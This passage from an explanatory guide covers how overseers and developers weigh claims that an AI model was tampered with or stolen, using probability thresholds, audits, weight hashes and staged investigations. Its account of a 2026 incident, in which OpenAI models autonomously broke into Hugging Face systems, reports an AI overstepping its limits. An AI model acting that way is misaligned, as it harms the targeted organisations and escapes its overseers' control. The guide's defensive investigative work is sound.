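| Open an investigation | Somebody altered the model | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Take the model offline | Somebody altered the model | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| Put the model back in service | The model is clean | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| Publicly accuse a suspect | That suspect did it | 40 | 2 | 95% |

In an earlier example, a model's admission that someone had altered it raised the probability of tampering from 1% to 23%. That is more than ten times the threshold for an investigation. If the model were already offline, the remaining 77% chance that it was clean would be too low to restore its access. The 23% is also far too low to accuse anyone, since it is divided among all the possible culprits.

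The decision to investigate doesn't depend much on the exact losses assumed. If the loss from a missed theft were only 10, the threshold would be 9%, and 23% would still exceed it. The decision about taking the model offline is much closer. If the loss were 100 instead of 50, the threshold would fall from 29% to 17%, and the overseer should take the model offline. Overseers should debate the size of a loss only where a plausible change would alter the decision.

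SOE had the thresholds roughly backwards when it kept dropping agents to the Dutch network but jailed the two men who had escaped from the Germans.

A 2% threshold also makes it easy for hoaxers to waste an overseer's time. The solution is to investigate in stages. If searching the server logs for the text of a post takes a fiftieth of the effort of a full investigation, it is worth doing at a probability of 0.04%. The overseer can then move on to interviews and model comparisons only if the quick checks leave enough suspicion. It helps to write down the thresholds before any statement arrives, when nobody has a favourite explanation to defend.

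### An all-clear from a recovered model

Suppose an intruder controlled a developer's server for a week. The developer has now regained control, and the model on the server says, "Nobody has altered me. You can put me back in service." The security team thinks there is a 30% chance that the intruder altered the model.

By the earlier figures for such a denial, this answer lowers the suspicion only to about 29%, and the team needs to get it below 2%. If they run an audit as accurate as Egler and colleagues' best one and it raises no alarm, the suspicion falls to 16%. Getting it below 2% would take four such results in a row, assuming each audit has an independent chance of catching an alteration. In practice, an alteration that gets past an audit once will probably get past it again. The intruder is also unlikely to have left behind the training data that made the audit so accurate.

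A trusted copy of the weights from before the break-in makes the decision much easier. If its hash matches that of the recovered weights, the recovered weights are unchanged. If it doesn't, the developer can install the trusted copy and keep the recovered one as evidence. Customers then get their service back without anyone having to prove that the suspect model is clean.

The hash covers only the weights. Before restoring the service, the team should also rebuild the server, change the access keys, and compare the system prompt and any store of past conversations with versions from before the break-in. Otherwise a clean model could go back to following the intruder's instructions.

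If the intruder damaged the only recent copy, the developer has to choose between an older model and the recovered one, which is suspect. Given the consequences of each choice, the developer should use the older model. The recovered model's assurance has almost no bearing on that decision.

### An appeal from a copy that says it was stolen

A customer of a cheap, little-known AI service sends a developer this answer from the service's chatbot: "I am a stolen copy of your model. Please stop the people who are running me." Before this, the developer's security team put the chance of a theft at 0.5%. They think such a message has a 1% chance of reaching them if there has been a theft, and a 0.2% chance otherwise, because chatbots play roles and people play jokes. The message is five times as likely after a theft, so the probability rises to about 2.5%, which is just enough to justify an investigation.

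The service might be running stolen weights, reselling access by secretly passing questions to the developer's own API, or running a different model that imitates the original. Imitation is a serious possibility, given the distillation campaigns covered in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Suppose the team assigns a probability of 2.5% to stolen weights, 30% to a reseller and 67.5% to a different model.

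The team can question the service and compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. If genuine weights would pass this test 95% of the time and other models 19%, a pass raises the probability that the service is running stolen weights to only about 5%. A pass adds more to the probability that the service is a reseller, because a reseller would also supply genuine answers.

The team can easily test whether the service is reselling access by sending it a question containing a random string of words, then searching the developer's own logs for the string. If the string appears, the service is reselling access. If it doesn't appear in a search that would certainly have found it, the probability of stolen weights rises to about 16%. That gives the team good reason to search months of network records for a large transfer, preserve logs, and restrict access to the remaining copies of the weights.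 The evidence is still far too weak to accuse the service of running a stolen model.

None of these steps requires sending the chatbot a login. The team should also not tell the service what they suspect, because its owners could switch models before the tests finish. If the message had not included a service's name, the team would have nothing to test and would have to rely on their own records.

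### A public denunciation of the developer

In the earlier calculation, the forum post about the March tests raised the overseer's belief in the accusation from 10% to 19%. The overseer could be a regulator or the company's board. Given the costs in the table, 19% is easily enough to justify an investigation, but taking the model offline, as demanded in the post, would require 29%.

The company may reply that an adversary has compromised its model. Like a plain denial, this is very weak evidence, because the company would want to say it whether or not the accusation were true. Even proof of a compromise would not show that the accusation was false.

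The company also controls most of the evidence, including the test records, server logs and trusted copy. The overseer should ask whether the company could have supplied the evidence itself, just as they would for an adversary. A copy that the company calls trusted is more convincing if an outside body has held its hash since before the dispute. If an outside laboratory ran the March tests, its records are better evidence than the company's summary. Unlike tests of the model, emails and release decisions can show who knew about a failure.

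An overseer could decide in stages, first comparing the company's records with the laboratory's. If both show that the model passed, the case for a cover-up is weak, and the investigation can turn to who wrote the post. If the laboratory recorded a failed test that is missing from the company's records, the overseer should ask for the model to be taken offline while the company explains the gap. If the company refuses to open its records, that counts against it.

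### Who could judge independently

Whoever judges such a dispute needs technical skill, access to the evidence and no stake in the result. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute could compare the models, while a regulator or court could compel the company to hand over its records. A competitor would have the skill but also a motive to find fault. A security firm or research group could do the work under contract, but its independence would depend on whether it could choose what to examine and publish its findings without the company's approval.

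An incident in July 2026 shows how this can work when the developer's own model has caused harm. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to the police. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had carried out the intrusion.

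There was good reason to believe OpenAI's central claim, because the admission was against its interests in an obvious way and Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion independently. OpenAI's account of how and why the intrusion happened deserved more caution, since a company might play down its own carelessness or exaggerate an incident that makes its models look powerful. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported calls for more transparency.

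In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done. It said it was also working with METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. OpenAI brought in these reviewers itself, which is better than reviewing its own conduct alone but weaker than an investigation that somebody else commissions.

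Hugging Face had its own evidence and published a 23-page report on the same day (Fortune, 2026), while OpenAI was still promising a fuller account in the coming weeks. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report, so the two companies' accounts were not fully independent. But Hugging Face had its own records of the break-in whether or not OpenAI cooperated. When a model accuses its own developer, there may be no outside party with such records.

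### What to tell the public while the answer is unknown

Hugging Face's first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), is a useful example of what to say early on because it showed readers which questions had answers and which didn't. It reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. It also said the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models and was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

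A company responding to the forum post could say something like this: "We do not know who wrote this post. We searched our logs for the official service from 1 May to 4 June and did not find the text. That does not rule out a copy running elsewhere. An outside laboratory is checking our March test records, and we will publish its findings, or explain any delay, by 30 June."

The dates and scope of the search matter. "We have found no evidence of a theft" means little unless the search was thorough enough that it would probably have found one. If a search has an 80% chance of finding signs of a real theft and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the probability of theft from 10% to about 2%. If the search has only a 10% chance of finding those signs, the probability falls only to about 9%.

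The company should not announce that its model has been hacked just because the post is embarrassing. It also should not call the post a confession or say that "the AI admits" anything, since both phrases assume the model wrote it and knew what had happened. Journalists should be equally careful. A regulator that opens an investigation should explain that the threshold for opening one is low, because readers may otherwise take the investigation as evidence of guilt.

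Investigators should keep some details of their checks private until the investigation ends. If they reveal that they are looking for a particular log entry or asking about a test that never existed, the adversary can prepare for it. Investigators can say that they are withholding details, share them with the independent reviewer, and publish them afterward. If the company makes an early statement that turns out to be wrong, it should correct it just as prominently, even if the correction supports the accusation.
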